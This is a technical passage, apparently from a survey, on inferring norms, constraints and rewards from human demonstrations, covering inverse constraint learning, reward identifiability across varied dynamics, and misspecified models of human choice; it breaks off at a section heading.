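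In an intermediate case, the learner can choose the rewards but not the surroundings. What it can learn then depends on how much the available ways of acting differ. If every route to the station crosses the garden once, the learner can't find out how much the walker minds crossing it, whatever reward it offers for arriving early.

The paper also recommends that if the learner makes a mistake halfway through a task, the person should demonstrate from that point. Someone who starts again from the beginning may never get into the situation the learner handled badly.

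### Learning a limit instead of a penalty

Kim and colleagues learn limits instead of penalties, with a method they call multi-task inverse constraint learning. A constraint $c$ assigns a cost to each action in each state, and $J(\pi, c)$ is the total cost that a policy $\pi$ can expect to run up, which must not exceed zero. (Some costs can be negative.) The learner has demonstrations from experts on $K$ tasks, the reward for each task, and a set of candidate constraints. It then plays a kind of game against itself:

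1. It discards every candidate that any of the experts violates, and picks one of the others to start with.
2. For each task, it trains a policy $\pi^k$ to earn as much reward as possible within the current constraint. It does this by subtracting the cost from the reward and increasing the weight of the cost until the policy complies.
3. It compares these policies with the experts' policies $\pi_E^k$ and moves to the constraint that counts most heavily against its own behaviour relative to theirs:

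$$\max_{c} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ J(\pi^k, c) - J(\pi_E^k, c) \big]$$

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, taking the policies from earlier rounds into account as well, and keeps the constraint that does best on separate data.

In the first round, a learner with no rule about gardens cuts across the garden, while the experts go round it. A constraint against crossing the garden distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the experts', so the learner adopts it. In the next round the learner goes round too, and can no longer do better than the experts by doing something they avoid. The variety of tasks helps in step 1, as it did in the kitchen, because a candidate constraint that also forbids the lawn next to the garden is ruled out as soon as any expert walks over the lawn.

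*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen et al., 2023) proves that a shared limit sometimes can't be expressed as a shared penalty, even if the learner knows everyone's rewards. The counterexample has one state and two actions, which can be pictured as a choice between two paths across a lawn. To let the grass recover, a rule says that nobody may take either path on more than half of their trips. One walker likes both paths equally, and the other gains 1 more from the right-hand path. If both follow the rule, each walker uses each path half the time. Penalties could explain the first walker's behavior only if they were equal on both paths, and the second walker's only if the penalty on the right-hand path were higher by 1, so no single set of penalties explains both.

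Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because their method weights the cost separately for each task. Alternating is optimal for both walkers if the right-hand path has a cost of 1, weighted 0 for the first walker and 1 for the second. So people share the limit, and the weight needed to enforce it depends on what each of them stands to gain.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give one condition under which the data identify the constraint exactly, up to its scale. They describe each expert by how often it takes each action in each state. On a grid with 25 squares and four moves, this gives 100 frequencies per expert, and the constraint is a list of 100 costs. Experts that reach the constraint's limit lie on a flat boundary between permitted and forbidden behaviour. Just as two points fix a line and three fix a plane, it takes 100 experts to fix this boundary. All must act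 optimally, and none may behave like a mixture of the others.

Each expert must also be able to earn more by breaking the constraint. An expert with nothing to gain from a violation lies somewhere inside the permitted region and doesn't show where the region ends. This applies in 100 dimensions just as it does in the garden example, where trips that gain nothing from crossing don't count towards the total, however many there are.

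Even demonstrations from 100 experts can't fully identify the norm within a single environment. An expert's visit frequencies have to add up to one, and nobody can leave a square more often than they enter it or start there, so the frequencies can't vary in every possible way between experts. This ambiguity doesn't affect which behaviour is permitted in that environment, but it may matter if the dynamics change.

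Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strict a goal, because it requires the right cost even in places no task would lead anyone to. Their second result is a weaker guarantee that holds when tasks are drawn independently from some distribution. After enough tasks, the learner will, on average over new tasks from that distribution, earn nearly as much reward as the experts and violate the true constraint only slightly more than they do. The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Squaring the number of candidates therefore less than doubles the number of tasks, while halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

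A learner can do well on average while ignoring a norm. If only one task in a thousand gives anyone a reason to break a plate, a learner that ignores the norm against breaking plates does badly on one task in a thousand and still has an excellent average. A designer who cares about that norm should include far more such tasks than everyday life would supply.

The experiments show how variety and prior assumptions can substitute for each other. When the only candidate constraints were linear functions of speed, the method recovered a simulated robot's speed limit almost exactly from one task. A harder test used a maze whose walls a four-legged robot could walk through, at a penalty of one unit per step. The experts avoided the walls on their way to ten different goals, one per task. A neural network trained on one task marked false walls that would have blocked more than half of the others.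 When trained on all ten, it approximately recovered the real walls.

Training ten separate networks and then averaging their outputs or taking the maximum did not work. A likely reason is that each network has to guess about the areas its own expert never visited, and combining the guesses doesn't correct them. With pooled data, a visit by any expert is evidence during training that there is no wall in that place. Ten datasets from ten tasks are therefore more useful if the learner analyses them together.

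### Cheaper paths that nobody took

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if a person is good at a task and passes up a more efficient path, that path must break some rule. They therefore list the more efficient paths and look for the forbidden areas that would explain why the person took none of them.

In one example, the tasks are short trips on a 5-by-5 grid with a forbidden U-shaped area. Initially, any combination of squares might be forbidden, which gives about 33.6 million possibilities. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration.

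| Demonstrations so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the paths people took | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper paths they passed up | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three possibilities differ only in whether one square, the other or both are forbidden. No further trip can show which is right, because no task has an easier path that goes through just one of the two squares.

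When someone walks to the goal in a straight line, the learner finds out which squares are permitted but nothing about which are forbidden, because there was no shorter path to reject. Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can only learn the outer edge of a forbidden area, to a depth of one step. For example, any path to the middle of a garden on foot first crosses the flower bed at its edge, so a rule against crossing the flower bed already explains why nobody took that path. This gap matters if the learner controls a drone, which can reach the middle without crossing the edge.

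The inference also depends on people being good at the task, since a walker may miss a short cut because they didn't notice it. With human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly forbidden only if its cost was more than 10% lower than that of the path the driver took. They gave the other lower-cost paths a probability of being forbidden that fell as their cost approached that of the driver's path.

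### When nobody knows the task rewards

All of these methods require knowing what the person stood to gain, which a designer rarely knows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in the field assume rewards are observable so that the constraints can be identified, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

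If the assumption is false, the learner can get the penalty wrong. Suppose the way round the garden has a view that the walker values at 5 minutes, and the learner doesn't know this. The walker's refusal to cross at 6 minutes and decision to cross at 17 then imply a penalty between 1 and 12, but the learner still concludes that it is between 6 and 17. If the view is worth 6 minutes or more, the walker could behave the same way with no norm at all. More trips won't expose the error, because a walker with a penalty of 7 and a view worth 5 behaves exactly like one with a penalty of 12 and no view.

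One remedy is to measure how much the walker values the view separately. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DEMONSTRATE*, wanted a robot arm to learn both the aims of tabletop tasks and the areas to avoid. Because estimating the two together is often ambiguous, they collected two equal-sized sets of demonstrations for each task, one in which the forbidden area doesn't affect the best path and one in which it does. They learned the aims from the first set, then used them to find the forbidden area from the second. For the walker, this would mean first recording some choices between scenic and fast routes with no garden nearby. The drawback is that the designer has to know in advance where the norm changes the best choice, which is harder for an unwritten norm than for a box on a table.

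Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, assume that they know which features a task reward can depend on, but not the reward itself. Their method infers one overall reward from the demonstrations, then finds the task reward, built only from those features, that explains as much of the behaviour as possible. It treats the remainder as the constraint. In one test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The task reward could depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so the method attributed the tilt limit to the constraint. Across three simulated settings, the method completed up to 72% more tasks in new scenarios than the next best method.

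This is another form of the low-capacity assumption from the previous section, and the choice of features determines whether the method attributes a behavior to the task or to the constraint. A norm against carrying trays through a certain doorway concerns position, so the method might attribute it to the task. It would attribute a demonstrator's habit of tilting the tray slightly to the left to the constraint if left tilt were not among the task features.

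Lindner and colleagues don't need to know the rewards, provided that every demonstrator respects the limits and the limits apply to weighted sums of known features. Suppose one safe driver averages 4 minutes of speeding and no close passes per trip, and another averages no speeding and 2 close passes. Then a driver who averages 2 minutes of speeding and 1 close pass is also safe, because the average of two totals within a limit is also within that limit. The method permits exactly such mixtures of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that everything it permits is safe, and that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

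The drawback is that the method treats everything outside the mixtures as forbidden, including things nobody happened to want. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may do very badly on a new task. With enough varied demonstrators, however, the permitted set can grow to include everything useful. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned the limits from cars turning left and right, then had a car go straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, the car performed well and safely, but it stopped before the junction when the software found no permitted way through. Cars that used a shared penalty from inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to others, probably because the penalty was the wrong size for the new task.

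Requiring every demonstrator to be safe is a serious restriction when learning norms. If the data include a few habitual speeders, the method will permit their speeding and any mixture of it with other people's driving.

More recent work has also tried to avoid assuming a known reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled demonstrations from people with different aims. The method groups the demonstrations, infers a reward for each group, and adds a shared constraint if it makes the combined data sufficiently more likely. On a 6-by-6 grid, with ten trips by someone who liked grass and ten by someone who liked rocks, it found both preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several ordinary squares that neither had visited, because forbidding an unused square removes alternatives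 and so makes the observed paths more likely. Only a threshold stops the method from forbidding every unused square. The simulated walkers were physically unable to enter the water, so the example contains no evidence of anyone giving up something they could have had.

Other researchers have built on Kim and colleagues' game. *ILCL* (2025) extends it to rules about the order and timing of events, and tests the learned rules in new, randomly generated environments. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the game to train functions that keep a robot within safe states, but still assumes the reward for each task is known.

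### Decisions under uncertainty

Hardly anyone will break a plate on purpose to save time, but the norm against it still affects how many plates people carry at once. Suppose someone makes a second trip, which takes 30 seconds, to avoid a 5% risk of dropping a plate. For that person, a broken plate must be at least as bad as losing 30/0.05 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. If the same person accepts a 1% risk to save 30 seconds, a broken plate is at most as bad as losing 30/0.01 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. Varying the risk therefore bounds the penalty for a broken plate from both sides, even if no plate breaks.

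*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses choices of this kind. One example is an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If the traveller has a negative result from a perfectly accurate test, every official lets them go, regardless of views on freedom and public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test, officials may differ, and their decisions show how they weigh quarantining a healthy person against releasing an infected one.

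In the model, the official estimates the probability $q$ that the traveller is sick and imposes quarantine if $q \geq c$. The threshold $c$ is the cost of detaining a healthy traveller, on a scale where that cost and the cost of releasing a sick one add up to 1. An official who releases travellers with a 20% chance of being sick and detains those with a 40% chance has a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4, and so treats releasing a sick traveller as 1.5 to 4 times as bad as detaining a healthy one.

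To estimate the threshold to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738. If every case is clear-cut, $p_c$ is 0 and no number of decisions is enough. Collecting only easy cases, on which everyone agrees, may look like good quality control, but it removes the evidence about how people trade one wrong against another.

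This approach requires known probabilities instead of a known task reward, and these can be just as hard to obtain. If the official overestimates the risk, the learner would wrongly infer a strict standard. Laidlaw and Russell show that the learner can still recover the threshold when people ignore part of the evidence, though it needs many more decisions if the ignored part is unknown. They assume that people minimise expected loss, which people often don't do.

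They suggest estimating the threshold separately for different groups of cases, for example to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to patients with and without insurance. A designer could do the same across tasks. If someone accepts the same risk to the plates for each minute saved when cooking, serving and clearing up, a single penalty can explain their choices in all three tasks. If the accepted risk differs, the person may care more about the plates in some tasks than in others, or may misjudge how slippery they are after washing.

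## Varying the dynamics in which people act

Some flatmates share a hallway with a lamp. Late in the evening, anyone who passes can press the switch or leave it alone. One flatmate presses it 88% of the time when the lamp is on and 12% of the time when it is off. Perhaps this person wants the hallway dark, or perhaps they don't care about the light and just follow a rule to press the switch only when the lamp is on.

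Besides changing what the flatmate stands to gain, as in the previous section, we can learn more by changing what the switch does. Suppose a timer breaks, so that the lamp turns on or off every minute unless someone presses the switch. Anyone who wants darkness has to press the switch when the lamp is off, to keep it off, and do nothing when it is on. Someone who follows the rule about the switch behaves as before.

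| Chance of pressing | Wants the hallway dark | Follows the rule about the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lamp, on | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary lamp, off | 12% | 12% |
| Faulty lamp, on | 12% | 88% |
| Faulty lamp, off | 88% | 12% |

These figures come from the noisy-choice model with a discount factor of 0.5. The person who wants darkness loses 4 points for every minute the lamp is on. The rule-follower loses 2 points each time they break the rule by pressing or not pressing.

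### Why one setting leaves the reward open

With only the ordinary lamp, these two reward functions are a small sample of those that fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of them. Let $v(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$, counting everything that is likely to follow. Choose any numbers at all for $v$. Then the reward function

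$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy $\pi$, with $v$ as its value function. Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is the amount of noise in the person's choices (1 for the lamp).

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere in the formula gives Rawat and Rust's reward for the slippery floor, which is the logarithm of how often people take each action. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make a choice like this, which amounts to assuming that people don't look ahead.

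With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ unknowns. The lamp example has four rewards and two observed frequencies, which leaves two unknowns. One is the harmless constant, and the other is the difference between wanting darkness and following the rule.

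Any two reward functions that fit the same policy in the same setting differ by what researchers call potential shaping. It works like a deposit on a bottle. People pay when they take the bottle and get the money back when they return it, so the deposit doesn't affect where they choose to carry it in between. In the same way, one can attach a number $\Upsilon(s)$ to each state, add it when the person enters and take it away when they leave:

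$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$$

A reward function can be changed by giving each state a number and adding to each step's reward the next state's number, multiplied by the discount factor, minus the current state's number. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this change never affects which behaviour is best.

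In the lamp example, let $\Upsilon$ be −4 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. For the person who wants darkness, shaping changes the reward for switching the lamp off from −4 to −4 + 0 + 4 = 0. The reward for leaving it on becomes −4 − 2 + 4 = −2, the reward for switching it on becomes 0 − 2 − 0 = −2, and the reward for leaving it off is 0. These are the same as the rewards of the person who follows a rule about the switch, so shaping can turn a reward based on the light into one based on that rule.

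### When two settings are enough

Whether a reward change counts as shaping depends on where actions lead, so a change that doesn't affect behavior under one set of dynamics can affect it under another. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward remains ambiguous across two settings only if some change other than adding a constant counts as shaping in both.

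Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a designer can run before collecting any data. Let $T^1_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to each other state in setting 1, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. If two people have the same reward function and one acts in each setting, their behaviour fixes it up to a constant exactly when

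$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a}\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{b} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{b}\\ \vdots & \vdots\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and the matrix has one row of blocks for each action. The rank is the number of independent equations that the two settings provide. There are $2|S|$ unknown values, and the missing 1 is the constant that no behaviour can reveal.

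The lamp has two states, on and off, so the rank has to be 3. In setting 1, action $a$ (leave the switch alone) stays in the same state and action $b$ (press it) moves to the other one. If setting 2 has another ordinary lamp, the right half of the matrix is a copy of the left half. The rank is then 2, and identification fails however many evenings anyone records. If setting 2 has the faulty lamp, the effects of the two actions are swapped:

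$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 1 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.5 & -0.5 & 1\\ 1 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ -0.5 & 1 & 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 3. To see what the extra equation does, let $d$ be the value of having the lamp on minus the value of having it off in setting 1, and let $e$ be the same difference in setting 2. For the person who wants darkness, the frequencies in the table above give

$$0.5d - 1.5e = 4, \qquad 1.5d - 0.5e = -4$$

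The only solution is $d = e = -4$. Substituting these values into the formula for $r$ gives a reward that is 4 points lower whenever the lamp is on, whatever the person does with the switch. With two ordinary lamps, both equations would reduce to $d = e$, which is true whenever the two are the same number.

Fairly modest differences between settings can pass the test. Rolland and colleagues used a 100-square grid where some moves went to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. Observing one agent with 20% random moves and another with 40% was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

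The settings can also differ only in how patient the people are. In the lamp example, one person with a discount factor of 0.5 and another with 0.9 would be enough, even if both had the ordinary lamp. But the learner would have to know both discount factors, which can't be observed directly.

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state, and not on the action, is a poor choice for learning norms, because many norms are about conduct, such as taking turns or knocking before entering. Under this assumption, one setting can be enough. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for this, and the ordinary lamp meets it. The learner would conclude that the flatmate wants the hallway dark. It would conclude the same about the rule-follower, who behaves identically with the ordinary lamp, because a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent a rule about what to do with a switch.

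### Any setting the designer likes

Two settings are typically enough because noisy choices reveal how much someone cares. A person who presses 88% of the time has a stronger reason to press than one who presses 62%. A perfectly consistent person would press every time in both cases, so each observation would show only which option is better.

Amin and Singh worked with perfectly consistent agents of this kind and rewards that depend only on the state. Their main result is that a designer who can choose any dynamics needs surprisingly few environments to remove all the ambiguity except the choice of units. The method has two stages:

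1. Pair up the states, and let the agent in each pair either stay or move to the other state. This shows which of the two is better. The winners go on to the next environment, as in a knock-out tournament, until only the best state is left. The same procedure finds the worst one.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. Halving the interval for $\alpha$ in each new environment, as with the garden penalty, leads to the point where the agent is indifferent. This gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

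Each environment tests all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, finding the best state takes 7 environments, finding the worst takes 7, and measuring the rest takes 6.

A designer can't realistically rebuild a kitchen so that each spot in it leads to a lottery, but might be able to move some walls. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It might care only about $x$, or it might also find square $y$ rewarding and pass through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4 reveals that the agent will settle for $y$.

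They also tried to recover rewards from a single 10-by-10 maze in which the best square was worth 10 points. Even with the most favourable maze and settings they found, the estimate for the worst-estimated square was typically off by more than 5 points. Using several mazes reduces the error. A later section discusses which mazes to choose on a limited budget.

### Things that nobody in the data can change

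Some ambiguity remains however many settings the dataset includes. Suppose the landlord controls the heating. The tenants' behaviour shows what they do in a cold flat, such as how often they put on a jumper. But a reward function that adds 100 points for every cold day fits that behaviour just as well, because the tenants get those points whatever they do. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. Varying the weather between settings doesn't remove the ambiguity.

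This doesn't matter for a robot that also has no control over the heating, but a robot with access to the thermostat might turn the heating off to collect the 100 points. So a designer has to ask whether the learner can change anything that the demonstrators could not.

An incorrectly recovered reward can be harmless, as in an experiment on a grid where wind pushed the agent in one of four directions, regardless of what the agent did. Observing more agents, each with a different pattern of wind, narrowed down the reward, but adding agents beyond the fourth didn't help. The recovered reward was still wrong, yet an agent trained on it behaved correctly under a new pattern of wind. Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for when this works. A reward learned in two settings will work in a third if observing someone in the third would add no further information about the reward.

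Restricting the reward to known features can remove the ambiguity. Their example models a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states, so the rank should be 799, but for two firms facing different amounts of random variation it was only 552. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. With that assumption, they recovered all three weights exactly, leaving not even a constant undetermined.

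The approach works because no weighted sum of those three features can represent a preference for good years alone. The designer has ruled out that preference in advance, which is reasonable for a firm but harder to justify for people. For example, if the hallway features don't include whether anyone is asleep, the learner can't discover that the flatmates care about it.

### How different the settings need to be

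The rank condition is either met or not, and with a finite amount of data, meeting it may do little to identify the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one worth a point and the other worth nothing. In setting 1, the agent ends up in the worthless state 75% of the time, whatever it does. In setting 2, it ends up there 25% of the time, except that one action in one state changes that probability very slightly. That small change is enough to satisfy the rank condition, but a reward function with the opposite sign, which favours the worthless state, still explains both agents' behaviour almost perfectly. In a third setting, where actions do matter, an agent trained on this reversed reward seeks out the wrong state.

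The distance between two settings can be measured with principal angles. Each setting has a set of reward changes that are invisible in it, called shaping changes. This set can be pictured as a flat sheet through the origin in the space of all reward functions. The first principal angle between two sheets is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen.

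The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant is invisible everywhere. The second angle is the one that matters for identification. If it is zero, the sheets share another direction and the rank condition fails. If it is small, they nearly share one, and only very precise data can show which reward is right. Suppose both agents' behaviour is within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward. Then an agent trained on that reward will be within

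$$\epsilon = \frac{\hat\epsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of optimal under the true reward in any other setting, where $\theta_2$ is the second angle and $C$ depends on the problem.

For the ordinary and faulty lamps, $\cos\theta_2$ is 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. If the timer failed only one minute in twenty, the angle would be about 2.3 degrees. The rank condition would still hold, but with the same $C$ the guaranteed error would be about 480 times as large. These are worst-case guarantees, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that they may be far too pessimistic. But they found a similar pattern in experiments where they recovered rewards from one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind. When the wind was stronger, the second angle was larger and the recovered reward worked better in a south wind or with the controls rearranged.

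The largest angle, by contrast, indicates whether a reward learned in one setting alone will work in another. If it is small, the reward carries over with little loss. With only two states, the second angle is also the largest, so the learner gains little from the flat whose timer rarely fails, but a learner that knows only the ordinary lamp would also do little harm there.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that however slightly the dynamics of two settings differ, some pair of reward functions is indistinguishable in one and as different as can be in the other. This sounds like the opposite of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result, but the two are compatible because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large rewards can be. Without a limit, one can add an enormous amount of shaping to a reward function.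 The shaping cancels exactly with the ordinary lamp, but with the slightly faulty lamp a small fraction remains, which can still be large enough to outweigh everything the flatmates care about. A designer can therefore improve the guarantee by limiting the size of rewards, for example by establishing that nobody minds the light more than they would mind losing an hour's sleep.

If no further setting is available, the learner can still choose sensibly among the remaining rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the usual practice of picking one more or less arbitrarily. They propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable remaining reward, and reporting how bad that case is. How bad it is depends on how the reward will be used. In the garden example, an estimate of 11.5 minutes could be wrong by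 5.5 minutes, but it was good enough to predict every choice at gains of 2 and 30. This approach assumes that the true reward is among those remaining, and whether it is depends on the premises used to rule out the others.

### Whether people want the same thing in every setting

All the two-setting results assume that the demonstrators share one reward function. Suppose the people in the flat with the ordinary lamp want darkness, while the people in the flat with the faulty lamp follow the rule about the switch. Both groups press 88% of the time when the lamp is on and 12% when it is off. The learner will conclude that everyone follows the rule, and nothing in the data will contradict it. This is the four-cell problem with flats in place of tasks, and it has the same remedy, which is to observe the same people with both lamps.

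Larger problems allow a partial check of the premises. Two settings with 100 states and four actions supply 600 independent frequencies, while the shared reward has only 399 unknowns, which leaves 201 spare equations. If no single reward fits all the frequencies, at least one premise is wrong. The two lamps leave only one spare equation, and the mixed-up flats happen to satisfy it. A designer should check for misfit before trusting the reward, although a misfit doesn't show which premise failed.

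The premise that the reward stays fixed when the dynamics change can fail even for one person. Flatmates may stop blaming one another for the light once they know that the timer is broken. Someone who kept the hallway dark because the others expected it then has less reason to, so that person's reward has changed along with the dynamics. One would expect this on Bicchieri's account of social norms. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single person whose surroundings change over time. This avoids mixing up different people, but the person's reward may still change with the surroundings.

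### Whether the model of choice is right

The equations for the lamp translate frequencies into points using a particular model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals if nobody knows the right model. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, biases included. The learner sees only the result, and many pairs give the same one:

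- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the reverse of all this, and the planner always takes the worst action.

Adding more settings doesn't separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. For any sensible account of a person, there is another in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so both accounts imply the same actions in every setting. For example, a flatmate who wants darkness and is good at getting it presses the same switches as one who loves light and is systematically bad at getting it, whether the lamp works or not.

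Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account isn't the simplest. Given a full description of someone's behaviour, it takes only a short line of code to add that the person wants to do exactly that. A sensible account has to describe the person's biases in detail, including how much irrelevant numbers affect what they are willing to pay, an effect that is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs.

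"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply. These are assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and are unrelated to social norms. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

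The argument is correct, but it allows any planner at all, and weak assumptions exclude the strangest ones. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the possibility that the flatmate loves light. A designer can also collect other evidence, such as whether the flatmate looks pleased or annoyed when the lamp goes out. Using this evidence requires assuming that annoyance is a sign of not getting what one wants, but few people would dispute that.

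The more practical worry is a model that is roughly right but wrong in some detail. Skalse and Abate work out which errors the standard models can tolerate:

| What the learner assumes | Errors that do no harm |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | None |
| People choose better actions more often | A wrong noise level. If only the best course of action matters, also any other pattern in which people choose the best action most often and every action sometimes |
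| The same, but people also allow for their own future noise | A wrong noise level |

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless here because it only rescales the reward, but it matters when comparing people. Someone who loses 8 points a minute and chooses twice as noisily behaves exactly like someone who loses 4, so a flatmate who makes more mistakes looks like one who cares less. A learner that averages the flatmates' inferred rewards to find a shared component will underestimate the norm.

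None of the standard models is guaranteed to tolerate an error in the dynamics or the discount factor. Suppose leaving the dishes to soak saves someone 4 minutes now and annoys the flatmates three steps later. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 gives that annoyance an eighth of its full weight. If it is as bad as losing 20 minutes, it counts as only 2.5, so the person leaves the dishes. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 gives the annoyance a weight of 0.73 and infers that it can't be worse than losing about 5.5 minutes, which mistakes the person's impatience for indifference to the flatmates. Skalse and Abate note that real people don't seem to discount at a constant rate, although most methods assume they do.

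These are worst-case results, so it is less clear how often such errors cause trouble in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them. They also cite Shah and colleagues (2019), who had considerable practical difficulty learning the model of choice from data in a separate step. Improving the model therefore seems worthwhile, even if it can't be made perfect. A designer can help by recording what people believed about their surroundings. For example, a flatmate who hasn't noticed that the timer is broken will press the wrong switch for reasons unrelated to the light.

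### A known reward is still not a known norm

Suppose the learner knows that the flatmate loses 4 points for every minute the lamp is on. The flatmate may be respecting an agreement to keep the hallway dark after ten, trying to sleep, or saving electricity. All three motives give the same reward for the same states, so the flatmate would behave the same way with any lamp.

Changing the dynamics can show whether people care about an action or its result, but this isn't enough to tell norms from tasks, because both can concern either one. The norm against breaking plates is about a result, while the norm of knocking is about an action. Likewise, someone who washes the dishes wants clean plates, and someone who practises the piano wants to play.

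Even knowing everyone's reward function exactly doesn't determine which part of it they share, as the equations for shared components showed. Comparing one person's behavior with two lamps identifies only that person's reward for one task. To identify the shared part, the designer has to repeat the comparison with other people and other tasks, such as a flatmate who is staying up to read, and then restrict what the parts specific to each person or task can contain. Even if everyone dislikes the light in every task, this could be a preference they happen to share rather than a norm. To test this, the designer could tell a flatmate that the others no longer mind the light and see whether the lamp stays on.

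## Stable relations across data environments

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how people choose, and a slightly wrong model can make impatience look like indifference to the flatmates. Another approach avoids modelling choices. It uses records of what people did and whether others approved to look for features of the conduct that relate to approval in the same way wherever the records come from.

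In a hypothetical example, people on two neighbourhood message boards describe something they borrowed, and readers vote on whether the borrowing was all right. Readers approve 75% of the time if the borrower asked for consent and 25% of the time if not. Volunteers then archive the posts and rewrite many of the approved ones in formal language as examples for newcomers. On the first board, 90% of the approved posts and 10% of the others end up formal. On the second board, where the volunteers are less thorough, the figures are 80% and 20%. A learner sees only the archives, in which half of the borrowers asked for consent.

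On a third board, which the learner hasn't seen, the volunteers rewrite the posts that readers objected to so that the posts sound less rude. The table shows how often a guess based on each feature is right.

| | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from consent | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Guess from tone | 90% | 80% | 10% |

If the learner pools the first two archives and minimises its errors, it will base its predictions on tone. For example, when a borrower asked but the post was informal, readers approved only 35% of the time in the pooled data, so the learner predicts an objection. Its predictions are right 85% of the time on the first two boards and 10% of the time on the third.

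Formal tone is a spurious feature because it predicts approval in the collected data but doesn't cause it. A designer who knew about the rewriting could store the posts as readers saw them. Invariance methods are meant for cases where nobody knows which features are spurious in this way.

### Testing every set of features

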